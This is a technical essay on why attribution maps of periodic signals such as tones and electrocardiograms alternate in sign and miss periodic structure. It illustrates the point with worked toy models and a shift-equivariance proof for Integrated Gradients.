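# Attribution maps on signal data and the periodic structure they often miss

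## Signals, attribution maps and the meaning of sign

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, gives each value that enters a neural network a score for its contribution to the network's output. Researchers developed most attribution methods for photographs, where the scores form a picture that lies over the original, and later applied them to signals such as speech, heartbeats, brain activity and machine vibration. These signals tend to repeat, and experts interpret them by how they repeat. But the scores in the maps often switch between positive and negative from one moment to the next, and the signal's repeating structure is hard to find in them.

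Suppose a network that distinguishes a 200 hertz tone (200 cycles per second) from a 250 hertz tone receives one second of the lower one. The wave has 200 peaks and 200 troughs. No particular one of them is decisive, because the pitch lies in the spacing of all the peaks and would stay the same if any one were removed. An attribution method still has to assign a number to every peak and trough. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, use nearly the same example, a model that classifies the frequency of a single sine wave, and remark that it does not matter which minima or maxima a map highlights.

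### Signals in time and in frequency

A network receives a signal as samples, which are measurements at equal intervals. At a sampling rate of 8,000 hertz, one second of sound becomes a list of 8,000 numbers. The period is the number of samples after which the signal repeats, which is 8,000/200 = 40 for the lower tone and 32 for the higher one. Phase is an oscillation's position in its cycle at a given moment, usually written as an angle. Ten samples after a peak, the 200-hertz tone has completed a quarter of its cycle and is at 90 degrees, passing through zero as it falls. Ten samples later it is in a trough, at 180 degrees.

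Few natural sounds consist of a single oscillation. A voice has a fundamental frequency and harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues put the fundamental at 85–155 hertz for men and 165–255 hertz for women. A voice with a fundamental of 200 hertz also has harmonics at 400, 600 and 800 hertz. At 8,000 samples per second, each of these frequencies completes a whole number of cycles in 40 samples, so their sum also repeats every 40 samples, though it may not resemble a sine wave.

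The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a list of N samples xₙ as a sum of oscillations:

yₖ = (1/√N) Σₙ xₙ [cos(2πkn/N) − i sin(2πkn/N)]

Each yₖ is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the oscillation that completes k cycles over the whole recording, and its angle gives the phase. For example, the four samples (1, 0, −1, 0) make up one cycle of a cosine, and their DFT is (0, 1, 0, 1). The entry for k = 0 reflects the mean, which is zero here. The entry for k = 1 is the single cycle, and the last entry is its mirror image, which every real-valued signal produces. Delaying the signal by one sample gives (0, 1, 0, −1), whose DFT is (0, −i, 0, i). The sizes stay the same, but the angles of the nonzero entries turn by 90 degrees. The transform is linear, and its inverse recovers the samples exactly.

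A spectrogram adds time back in by showing the signal as an image whose columns hold the DFT magnitudes of successive short stretches. Cutting the one-second tone into ten stretches of 800 samples gives ten columns with rows 10 hertz apart, so 200 and 250 hertz are five rows apart. Stretches of 80 samples locate events to a hundredth of a second, but the rows are then 100 hertz apart and the two tones largely overlap.

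### The main methods on a model with three inputs

The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. Let f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ and let the input be (1, −2, −1). The output is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

The gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each input. For a linear model with weights (2, −1, 3), the gradient is (2, −1, 3) for every input. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value, so the input (1, −2, −1) gives (2, 2, −3).

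Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline x′: a reference input, often all zeros, that stands for the absence of a signal. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance that each value has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

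The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) shows why IG averages gradients. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. IG multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by 2 and gets 1.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the output itself. They then divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

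Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) Rₖ

Here a is a neuron's activation and w a connection weight. The total stays the same from layer to layer. The small model has one step, with inflows of 2, 2 and −3, so the result is again (2, 2, −3). But conserving the total does not determine the signs. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each inflow. Here it would give (2/7, 2/7, 3/7), which also sums to 1 but has no negative scores. They reject it because, for many classification problems, it is unrealistic for every input's score to have the same sign.

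Occlusion replaces one value at a time with the baseline and records how far the output falls. An input value's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, is the average change in the output when that input value is added, taken over every possible order of adding the input values one by one to an empty input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

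| Method | Score of input i | Scores in the example, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | 2, −1, 3 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ | 2, 2, −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | distance from baseline × average gradient | 2, 2, −3 |
| LRP | share of the output, passed back by layer | 2, 2, −3 |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) | 2, 2, −3 |
| Shapley value | average change when xᵢ joins | 2, 2, −3 |

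In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient times input, IG, occlusion and a common form of LRP give the same attributions on any linear model with a zero baseline. On nonlinear models they can differ, even for simple functions. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that IG gives the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley method splits it evenly. Occlusion would give each input 1, for a total of twice the output. The disagreement is also large on real networks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

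### What a plus and a minus mean

IG and Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means that their scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This gives their signs a definite meaning. A positive score contributes to raising the output from its baseline level and a negative score to lowering it, so in a classifier they are evidence for and against the class. A negative score is therefore different from a score of zero. In the example, the third input contributed more than either of the others, but in the opposite direction.

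The sign of a raw gradient instead gives the direction in which the output would move if the input value rose slightly. In the example, the second gradient is −1, so increasing x₂ would lower the output. The second contribution is +2 because x₂ is below zero and has raised the output relative to what it would be at zero. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments whose combined final value is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But if the amounts invested were $100,000 and $1,000, the first contributed $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000.

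Contributions exist only relative to a baseline. Changing the baseline from zero to (2, 0, −2), where the output is −2, changes the IG scores to (−2, 2, 3) for the same model and input. The new scores sum to 3, as completeness requires, but the first and third have changed sign. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits IG into two factors, the difference between input and baseline and the accumulated gradient, and here only the difference changed. Similarly, for a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP gives each value the score wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), so the sign depends on whether the value is above or below its average.

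Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) note in *TIMING* that the usual baseline for time series is zero. This is easy to defend for a microphone recording, where all zeros mean silence, but it causes two problems for a wave. First, Ancona and colleagues point out that no method can distinguish an input that equals the baseline from one that is missing. A pure tone passes through zero twice in every period, and a sample that falls exactly there scores zero under gradient times input, IG or occlusion, however the network uses it. Second, Jang and colleagues observe that IG's path from zero to the input scales all time points together and preserves the relations between them. For the 200-hertz tone, every point on the path is a quieter 200-hertz tone, so IG measures the effect of fading the tone but not of disrupting its periodic structure.

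Other baselines put other questions:

- *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) starts from a resting electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as a neutral state. The two recordings then have to line up in time, or the subtraction compares one part of a heartbeat with another.
- *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from brain recordings, runs IG both from zeros and from random noise. The noise has the mean and variance of the training data but none of its temporal patterns.
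- *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes data from particle physics in which zero is a poor choice, because a rotation angle of zero is a specific arrangement rather than missing information. IG is also blind to whatever the input and the baseline have in common.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear which question the scores answer. That seems right, but it helps only readers who know which baseline was used to produce the map. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) found no consensus on which baseline to use.

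Many methods designed for time series drop the sign and report only magnitudes. Jang and colleagues argue that common tests have made signed maps look worse than they are. These tests delete the highest-scoring points all at once and check whether the prediction changes. If some of those points were for the class and others against it, their effects cancel. On a task of predicting patient deaths from hospital records, deleting the top 10% of points by absolute IG score left 97.4% of predictions unchanged, compared with 85.5% when deleting by signed score. When they instead deleted points one by one and added up the changes, absolute IG did better than signed IG, and also beat three recent specialised methods (0.342 against 0.204 for the best of them). They acknowledge that an order that alternates between positive and negative points can inflate the new measure. Its results therefore deserve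 some caution for maps of oscillating signals, where such alternation is normal.

### Why a time point is not a pixel

Sundararajan and colleagues show an attribution map for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores are negative inside each lesion and positive on its rim, so they conclude that the network focuses on the boundary. The mixed signs don't make this map hard to interpret, because the neighbouring pixels form a lesion that a specialist can see, and the positive and negative regions correspond to parts of it.

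A time point in a wave has no such object around it. A peak sample of the 200-hertz tone has the same value as 199 others, so a reader can't infer the pitch from a map that singles it out. Setting that sample to zero reduces the strength of the 200-hertz component by only one part in 4,000. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, make the same point about occlusion in general: removing one or a few consecutive time steps can reveal a short distinctive shape but may barely alter a wave. The importance of a frequency is spread over the whole time axis, so each point receives a small share that is easy to overlook.

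The way scores are displayed adds to the difficulty. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, reviewed the ways researchers colour line plots by score and found the results hard to interpret even for experts, partly because high scores often appear right next to low ones. Readers expect a model to have learned temporal patterns, and a map of isolated points does not look like a pattern. *FreqLens* (2026) argues that scores per time step cannot directly identify periodic patterns, which is one reason to assign scores to frequencies instead. Images differ from signals only in degree. People do not perceive photographs pixel by pixel either, as Nielsen and colleagues note, but they group the pixels without effort.

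When a map of a periodic signal does not look periodic, we need to find out what the network computes and how much of that the map shows. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that reliably separates errors in the model from errors in the attribution method. Judging whether the map looks sensible is not a reliable test either. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their expectations over more faithful ones, meaning those that more closely match what the network does. For example, if every 250-hertz tone in the training data were louder than every 200-hertz one, a network could sort the tones by loudness alone, and a map with no trace of a 40-sample period might be correct.

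## Why the map of an oscillating signal changes sign

Nobody knows in advance what a trained network computes, so an alternating map could reflect the network, the attribution method, or both. If a model is short enough to write out, we can work out its computation and its map separately, then compare them. Four such models show where the signs come from. In the first three, a recording has N samples, and ω is the angle by which an oscillation advances from one sample to the next. For a 200-hertz tone at 8,000 samples per second, ω is 9 degrees. Every oscillation completes a whole number of cycles in the recording.

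### A fixed template

The simplest detector multiplies the signal by a stored cosine and adds up the products:

f(x) = Σₙ xₙ cos(ωn)

Its gradient is cos(ωn), which changes sign twice per cycle whatever the input is. Raising a sample increases the output where the template is positive and lowers it where the template is negative. If the input is a tone of the same frequency, A cos(ωn + p), then gradient times input is

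A cos(ωn + p) cos(ωn) = (A/2)[cos p + cos(2ωn + p)]

The model is linear, so IG from a zero baseline, occlusion and Shapley values all give these scores too. Each score has a constant part, (A/2) cos p, and a part that oscillates at twice the frequency of the tone. The oscillating part sums to zero over the recording, so the output is the sum of the N constant parts, (NA/2) cos p.

A score is negative when its constant and oscillating parts add up to less than zero, which happens when cos(2ωn + p) < −cos p. For phases p between −π and π, the angle 2ωn + p meets this condition on an arc of width 2|p| out of the full circle's 2π, so the fraction of negative scores is |p|/π. This fraction is approximate for real samples because a few score exactly zero.

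When the 200-hertz tone lines up with the template, no score is negative. Delaying the tone by 5 samples (45 degrees) makes about a quarter of the scores negative. At a delay of 10 samples, or 1.25 milliseconds, positive and negative scores balance and the output is zero. At 20 samples, no score is positive. These signs are correct because the template responds to phase, but that would also make it a poor pitch detector, since the tone sounds the same at every delay.

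### An energy detector

To respond to a tone at any phase, a model can compare the signal with both a cosine and a sine and add the squares:

f(x) = (Σₙ xₙ cos ωn)² + (Σₙ xₙ sin ωn)²

This is the squared size of the DFT at one frequency, without the factor 1/√N. For the tone A cos(ωn + p), the two sums are (NA/2) cos p and −(NA/2) sin p, so the output is N²A²/4 at every phase. The chain rule gives the gradient:

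∂f/∂xₙ = NA (cos p cos ωn − sin p sin ωn) = N xₙ

The gradient is a scaled copy of the tone. It alternates because raising a peak and lowering a trough both make the tone stronger. On the path from silence to the tone, the gradient grows in proportion to the volume, so its average is half its final value, and IG gives

IGₙ = N xₙ²/2 = (NA²/4)[1 + cos(2ωn + 2p)]

These scores are never negative and sum to the output, but they fall to zero twice in every cycle of the tone. For the 200-hertz tone, their peaks are 20 samples apart, so a reader who worked out the pitch from that spacing would get 400 hertz. The raw gradient repeats every 40 samples, as the tone does, but half of it is negative.

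Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that if multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ, then IG from a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by k. The template has k = 1 and the energy detector has k = 2. A large class of real networks also has k = 1, namely those without bias terms whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs (which replace negative values with zero) and ordinary pooling. IG and gradient times input are therefore identical on these networks. Hesse and colleagues note that the basic form of LRP also reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks, so switching among these three methods will not change the map on such networks.

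### Two tones in one signal

A classifier compares evidence for one class with evidence for another. Suppose its output is the energy at one frequency minus the energy at a second, and its input is x = u + v, where u is a tone at the first frequency and v is a tone at the second.

Each detector's gradient contains only the component to which it is tuned. The detector for u has gradient N uₙ, and its IG scores are (N/2)(uₙ + vₙ)uₙ. The detector for v gives (N/2)(uₙ + vₙ)vₙ. Both contain the product uₙvₙ, which cancels in the subtraction:

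IGₙ = (N/2)(uₙ² − vₙ²)

Take N = 8, with u completing one cycle at amplitude 1 and v two cycles at amplitude 0.5.

| n | u | v | Signal | IG, detector for u | IG, detector for v | IG, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
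| 5 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | | | | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The energies are 16 and 4, so the classifier clearly favours u, but two of the eight scores are negative. The sign of each score depends on which component is larger in magnitude at that sample. Samples 2, 4 and 6 all have the value −0.5, but their scores are −1, 3 and −1. Each sample is the sum of both tones, so it carries evidence for both classes, which the map combines into one number. The average score is 1.5, and eight times that average is the classifier's output. Subtracting the average from each score leaves 1.5, 0.5, −2.5, 0.5 and then the same four values again, which sum to zero.

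In a longer recording with tones at 200 and 250 hertz, uₙ² repeats every 20 samples and vₙ² every 16, so the map repeats only every 80. The tones themselves have periods of 40 and 32 samples. Someone searching the map for either period would not find it, even though the classifier measures only the strength of those two tones.

Subtraction is hard to avoid in practice. Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns raw class scores into probabilities by comparing them, and many explanations start from the probability. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that an input that only weakly raises a class's raw score can then receive a negative attribution for that class. For example, sample 0 contributes 3 to the detector for v but 6 to the rival detector, so its attribution is negative when we explain the probability of v's class.

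### A convolutional classifier for 1 and 4 hertz

Energy detectors are a simplification, but a small convolutional network can do nearly the same thing. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, built one by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. Its inputs are single cosines with random frequencies, centred on 1 hertz in one class and 4 hertz in the other. The network has one convolutional layer with two filters, one passing frequencies below 2.5 hertz and the other passing those above. It then applies a ReLU and averages over time, giving one output per class.

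The average of the ReLU's output measures the strength of the filtered tone. In *DC is all you need*, Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) showed that for a cosine of amplitude 1 this average is b/π, where b is the factor by which the filter amplifies that frequency. The ReLU sets the negative half of each cycle to zero, and the mean of the resulting signal is the amplitude divided by π. Without the ReLU, the average would be zero at every frequency. Even a filter with just two random, untrained weights gave different outputs for tones near 3, 5 and 10 hertz, because it amplified each differently.

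In the hand-built network, each filter lets one class through, and the average measures how much got through. Kechris and colleagues computed the IG map over time. It highlighted time points periodically, but they could not see from it how the input led to the output. When computed over frequencies, the same attribution falls only on the 1-hertz or the 4-hertz component.

With idealised filters, which pass their own band unchanged and block everything else, we can derive the time map. The network has no bias terms, so IG equals gradient times input. The ReLU lets the filtered tone through for half of each cycle, and this on–off pattern, passed back through the filter and divided by N, is the gradient. As a sum of oscillations, the pattern is

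1/2 + (2/π)[cos θ − (1/3) cos 3θ + (1/5) cos 5θ − …]

where θ is the phase of the tone. For a 4-hertz tone, the high-pass filter removes the constant 1/2 and keeps the rest. What remains is +1/2 where the tone is positive and −1/2 where it is negative, so the scores are |xₙ|/(2N). They are never negative and they pulse eight times per second.

The low-pass filter treats a 1-hertz tone differently. It keeps the constant and the 1-hertz term but blocks everything from 3 hertz upwards, which gives scores of

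(xₙ/N)[1/2 + (2/π) cos θ]

The values in this map are positive around the peak, negative on the way down, slightly positive at the bottom of the trough, and negative again on the way up. They are negative for about 29% of each cycle. Both maps sum to A/π for a tone of amplitude A. The two channels have mirror-image roles, but only one map changes sign, because a low-pass filter also passes constants. A reader who saw only the maps might well conclude that the network treats troughs differently in the two classes.

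### Why the map cannot be flat

Since the pitch of a tone depends on no particular peak, one might expect a good map to spread the credit evenly over the cycle. None of these methods can do that. Their scores have the form

Rₙ = xₙ cₙ

with some finite factor cₙ. For gradient times input, cₙ is the gradient, and for IG from zero it is the average gradient. Vielhaben and colleagues state that most LRP rules also ensure this form. Since such scores vanish at every zero crossing, the only map that is constant over the cycle is zero throughout. Nearby samples suffer as well. A sine wave spends about 6% of its time within a tenth of its peak value of zero, and unless cₙ is unusually large there, those scores are small.

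Attribution maps of photographs have the same blind spot. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes IG maps with a black baseline that mostly fail to highlight dark objects. A dark object stays in one place, and a viewer can see that the map has missed it. But a wave crosses the baseline value at regular intervals, so the gaps in its map form a periodic pattern that is easy to mistake for something the network has learned.

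The factor xₙ also tends to give loud samples more relevance. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) trained networks on recordings of spoken digits, one of them on raw waveforms of 8,000 samples. They report that LRP gave zero relevance to the silent padding at either end and marked mainly samples of large magnitude. Vielhaben and colleagues looked at a similar network and found the relevance spread rather evenly over the loud part of the recording, which made it impossible to tell from the map what strategy the network used.

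Loudness does not fully explain relevance, however. Becker and colleagues set 1% of the samples to zero and measured how well the network still recognised digits. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92% when they chose the samples at random, to 85% when they chose the loudest, and to 77% when they chose those with the highest LRP relevance. The factor cₙ therefore carries information about the network, though choosing the loudest samples produces about half of the drop seen with LRP.

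Another constant baseline only moves the gaps to the points where the signal equals the new constant. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) makes this point about images and proposes to average IG over many baselines from the dataset, a method called expected gradients. No single value is then unimportant by definition. On the energy detector, though, the result is not flat either. Suppose half the baselines are tones of the same frequency and amplitude as the input, the other half are tones that the detector ignores, and all have random phases. The average score is then

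(N/2)(xₙ² − A²/4)

About a third of each cycle now has negative scores, whereas the map had none with the zero baseline. The detector and the tone are the same, but the scores now measure how far this recording exceeds an average one.

### Whether the alternation is an error

We can check the signs in the two-tone classifier's map by setting each sample to zero. Doing this to sample 2, which has a negative score, raises the output from 12 to 14. Doing it to sample 0 lowers the output from 12 to 6. For all eight samples, the output changes in the direction expected from the IG score and by exactly twice the score's size, because every term of this model multiplies two samples and removing either one removes the whole term. Shapley values equal the IG scores here, since both methods split each product evenly between its two samples. By these tests, the map describes the classifier exactly.

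The map is hard to read because of its coordinates. The classifier bases its decision on two numbers, 16 and 4, but the map spreads them over eight time points, each of which mixes both. Kechris and colleagues contrast this with photographs, where a nearer object hides the one behind it, so a pixel shows only one of them. The components of a signal add together instead. In their example, a wrist sensor's signal combines the pulse with interference from other sources such as movement, so no single time point belongs only to the heart or only to the interference.

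This is not the only map that satisfies completeness, since a score of 1.5 for every sample also sums to 12. That uniform map would be far easier to read, but it would hide the fact that removing sample 2 strengthens the classifier's preference. Which map is better depends on whether the reader wants to know about individual samples or about the tones, and for a periodic signal it is usually the tones. The scores are exact in these small models, but in a trained network, max pooling and strides can add sign changes that have little to do with the signal.

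A common response is to change the signs after computing the map. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) compares keeping negative scores, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values. Absolute values worked best for IG on the paper's measure of relevant information. On the two-tone map, the scores total 14 with negatives set to zero and 16 with absolute values, but the output is 12. Both methods remove the negative scores, so the reader can no longer see that samples 2 and 6 count against the class.

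Taking absolute values also cannot recover evidence that has already cancelled within a score. If both tones have amplitude 1, the classifier's scores become 0, 2, −4, 2, 0, 2, −4, 2, and its output is zero. Sample 0 is now the largest in the signal, with a value of 2, but it contributes 8 to each detector, and these contributions cancel to give a score of 0. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a related problem in images, where gradients of opposite sign at different points on the integration path can cancel at pixels the model demonstrably responds to.

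### Tests in which opposite signs cancel

The two equal tones also show how deletion tests can mislead when scores have mixed signs. If we rank the samples by the absolute size of their scores and set the top six to zero, the output is 0 both before and after, so the six samples appear irrelevant despite their large scores. But deleting them one at a time takes the output from 0 to 8, 12, 8, 3, 2 and back to 0, and the absolute changes add up to 24.

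Jang and colleagues call the underlying problem a sign-aligning bias: a map that picks weaker points which all push in one direction can beat a map that ranks every point correctly. They point out that simply discarding the negative scores of IG can yield what looks like state-of-the-art performance. Their one-by-one measure is called the cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

CPD(x) = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

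Here xₖ is the input after deleting the k points with the largest absolute scores, and F is the list of class probabilities. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. A companion measure deletes the lowest-scoring points instead, so a smaller total is better. Several methods that learn masks did badly on this measure because they tended to give zero importance to points that counted against the prediction.

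An alternating order slightly inflates CPD in the equal-tone example. Deleting the same six samples in an order that starts by switching between negative and positive scores raises the total from 24 to 26, so the gain comes only from the order.

*TimeSliver* (2026), another method for time series, tests positive and negative scores separately. To assess the negative scores, it masks the 2% or 5% of time points that count most strongly against the predicted class and checks whether the raw score of that class rises. For the positive scores, it keeps only the top-ranked points and retrains the model on them. The negative check works as intended on the original two-tone signal, where deleting both negative samples raises the output from 12 to 15. Separate tests seem safer for oscillating signals, because positive and negative contributions can't cancel each other.

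Jang and colleagues also changed the attribution method. Their version, TIMING, keeps random segments of the signal at their original values while the rest fades in from zero, and averages the scores over many choices of segments. This tests what happens when part of a rhythm is missing, which plain IG does not do. TIMING had the best CPD on all six real datasets compared with IG and other methods, but the margins varied widely. CPD rose from 0.752 with IG to 1.578 with TIMING on boiler sensor data, but only from 0.405 to 0.409 on freezer data. For predicting patient deaths, it rose from 0.342 to 0.366, a difference of about one standard error. Using random single points instead of segments gave values between 0.350 and 0.354 on this task.

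None of this removes the alternation. TIMING's scores keep the factor xₙ, so they are still zero at every zero crossing. In its simpler variant with random single points, if each point has an even chance of fading, every score on the two-tone classifier is 1.5 times its IG value. The signs therefore stay the same, and the map becomes 4.5, 3, −1.5, 3, repeated once. These scores total 18 for an output of 12, which illustrates the loss of completeness that Jang and colleagues acknowledge for TIMING.

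## When a map must repeat with the signal, and when it need not

The two-tone map has the scores 3, 2, −1, 2 and then the same four again, so it repeats, although it is neither flat nor free of negative values. Whether it respects the periodicity of its signal depends on which of four demands we make:

- The map moves with the signal. A recording that starts 5 samples later gets the same scores 5 samples later. This is shift equivariance.
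- The map repeats when the signal repeats.
- The map is constant over the cycle.
- The map singles out the signal's fundamental frequency and its harmonics.

### The demands on a tone and on a heartbeat train

The energy detector's map of the 200-hertz tone shifts with the tone when we delay it. The map repeats every 20 samples, so it also repeats every 40, the tone's period. Its DFT contains only a mean and a component at 400 hertz, with nothing at 200.

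The fixed template's map does not move with the tone, because the map's signs depend on the delay. It still repeats every 40 samples, because the template and the tone both do.

For a heartbeat train, let each beat consist of the six samples 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, and let a small network look for sharp peaks:

f(x) = Σₙ max(0, 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ − xₙ₊₁)

The last sample counts as a neighbour of the first. Only the sample with value 4 exceeds the average of its neighbours, so each beat adds 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 to the output. The IG scores for each beat are 0, −1, 8, −1, 0, 0. The negative scores are correct because raising either flank makes the peak less sharp. This map moves and repeats with the beats. Its DFT contains the beat frequency and two harmonics. The beat frequency is the weakest of the three in the map, although it is the strongest in the signal.

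| Demand | Template, tone | Energy detector, tone | Peak detector, heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with the signal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats with the signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant over the cycle | No | No | No |
| Singles out fundamental and harmonics | No | No | No |

None of these maps singles out the right frequencies, and a map over time is poorly suited to finding them. Any map that repeats every P samples consists of a mean plus oscillations at multiples of the repetition frequency, whatever the network computes. Finding those frequencies in the map is therefore no evidence that the network uses them. The peak detector gives a beat the same scores whether the next one follows after 3 zeros or after 30, so it does not use the rhythm.

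Requiring a constant map is too strict for a different reason, which is that such a map could never show where an abnormal beat is. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) separates two kinds of symmetry for reorderings of the inputs that never change a model's output. Weak symmetry requires equal scores only when the reordering also leaves the input itself the same, while strong symmetry requires them for every input. For the model x + y at the input (1, 3), IG gives 1 and 3, which weak symmetry allows and strong symmetry forbids. If a network is invariant to shifts, weak symmetry requires the map to repeat every P samples when the recording does. Strong symmetry would force all N scores to be equal on every recording, even one with a single abnormal beat among normal ones.

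### Why invariance makes the map repeat

Let Tᵏx be the signal x cyclically shifted k samples later, so that samples leaving the end re-enter at the start. We assume that the network f is invariant to cyclic shifts, so f(Tᵏx) = f(x) for every signal x and every k, and that the baseline x′ is constant, so Tᵏx′ = x′. The proof for IG has four steps.

1. The gradient moves with the signal. A small change to sample n of x has the same effect as that change to sample n + k of Tᵏx, because the two altered signals are again shifted copies of each other. Hence ∇f(Tᵏx) = Tᵏ∇f(x).
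2. IG's path moves too. Its points are x′ + α(Tᵏx − x′) = Tᵏ[x′ + α(x − x′)], since shifting does not change the baseline. By step 1, the average gradient along the path moves by k samples.
3. The difference between input and baseline also moves by k samples. IG multiplies it by the average gradient sample by sample, so IG(Tᵏx) = Tᵏ IG(x).
4. If x repeats every P samples, then Tᴾx = x. Therefore Tᴾ IG(x) = IG(Tᴾx) = IG(x), and the map repeats every P samples.

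In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) proved the first three steps for a family of methods that includes IG and gradient times input. Their proof covers any symmetry that only reorders the inputs. They also proved equivariance for methods, such as occlusion, that replace one value at a time with a baseline.

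The last step is a case of Curie's principle, which holds that any asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) proved that equivariant networks obey it. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* that the output of an equivariant map can also have more symmetry than its input. The energy detector's map, for example, repeats every 20 samples, but the tone repeats only every 40, so the tone and a copy delayed by half a period have the same map. But if the signal repeats exactly and its map does not, the asymmetry must come from the network, the baseline or randomness in the method.

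The proof compares each score only with the one P samples later. It doesn't constrain the pattern within a cycle, so the sign changes and the gaps at zero crossings can remain.

A map can also repeat when the model is not invariant to every shift. The same steps work for the single shift k = P, so it is enough that shifting by P leaves the output unchanged and that the baseline repeats every P samples. The template meets both conditions for the 200-hertz tone. The premises can also be relaxed by letting the baseline move with the input. For a spectral variant of IG, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that the map then moves with the input too. The same reasoning covers ordinary IG with a resting heartbeat as the baseline, which has to line up with the recording anyway.

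### Testing the result on electrocardiograms

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured how closely common methods follow this theory. For a method e, their equivariance score is

Equiv(e, x) = (1/N) Σₖ cos[e(Tᵏx), Tᵏe(x)]

where cos denotes the cosine similarity between two maps. We compute the map of the shifted signal, compare it with the shifted map of the original, and average over all shifts. A score of 1 means that the two maps always agree up to their overall scale.

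The test set contained 1,000 electrocardiogram signals, each a single heartbeat of 187 samples labeled normal or abnormal. The network had three convolutional layers, whose filters moved one sample at a time, followed by an average over the whole signal. It used circular padding, so a filter reaching past one end of the signal continued at the other. These choices make the network exactly invariant to all 187 cyclic shifts.

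The results agreed with the theory. The methods that clearly failed were Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients using random baselines, and feature permutation, which replaces values at random. Both also failed on other kinds of data. In clothing images the paper uses to illustrate the problem, Gradient SHAP's maps before and after a shift had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.21, although the network's predictions did not change.

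A map that uses random baselines can still be equivariant. If every shifted copy of a baseline is equally likely, the map averaged over all baselines moves with the signal, as in the earlier energy-detector example with random phases. A map made from a few draws will deviate from that average. If all the baselines are heartbeats with their peaks at the same position, more draws will not help, because the average baseline also has its peaks there.

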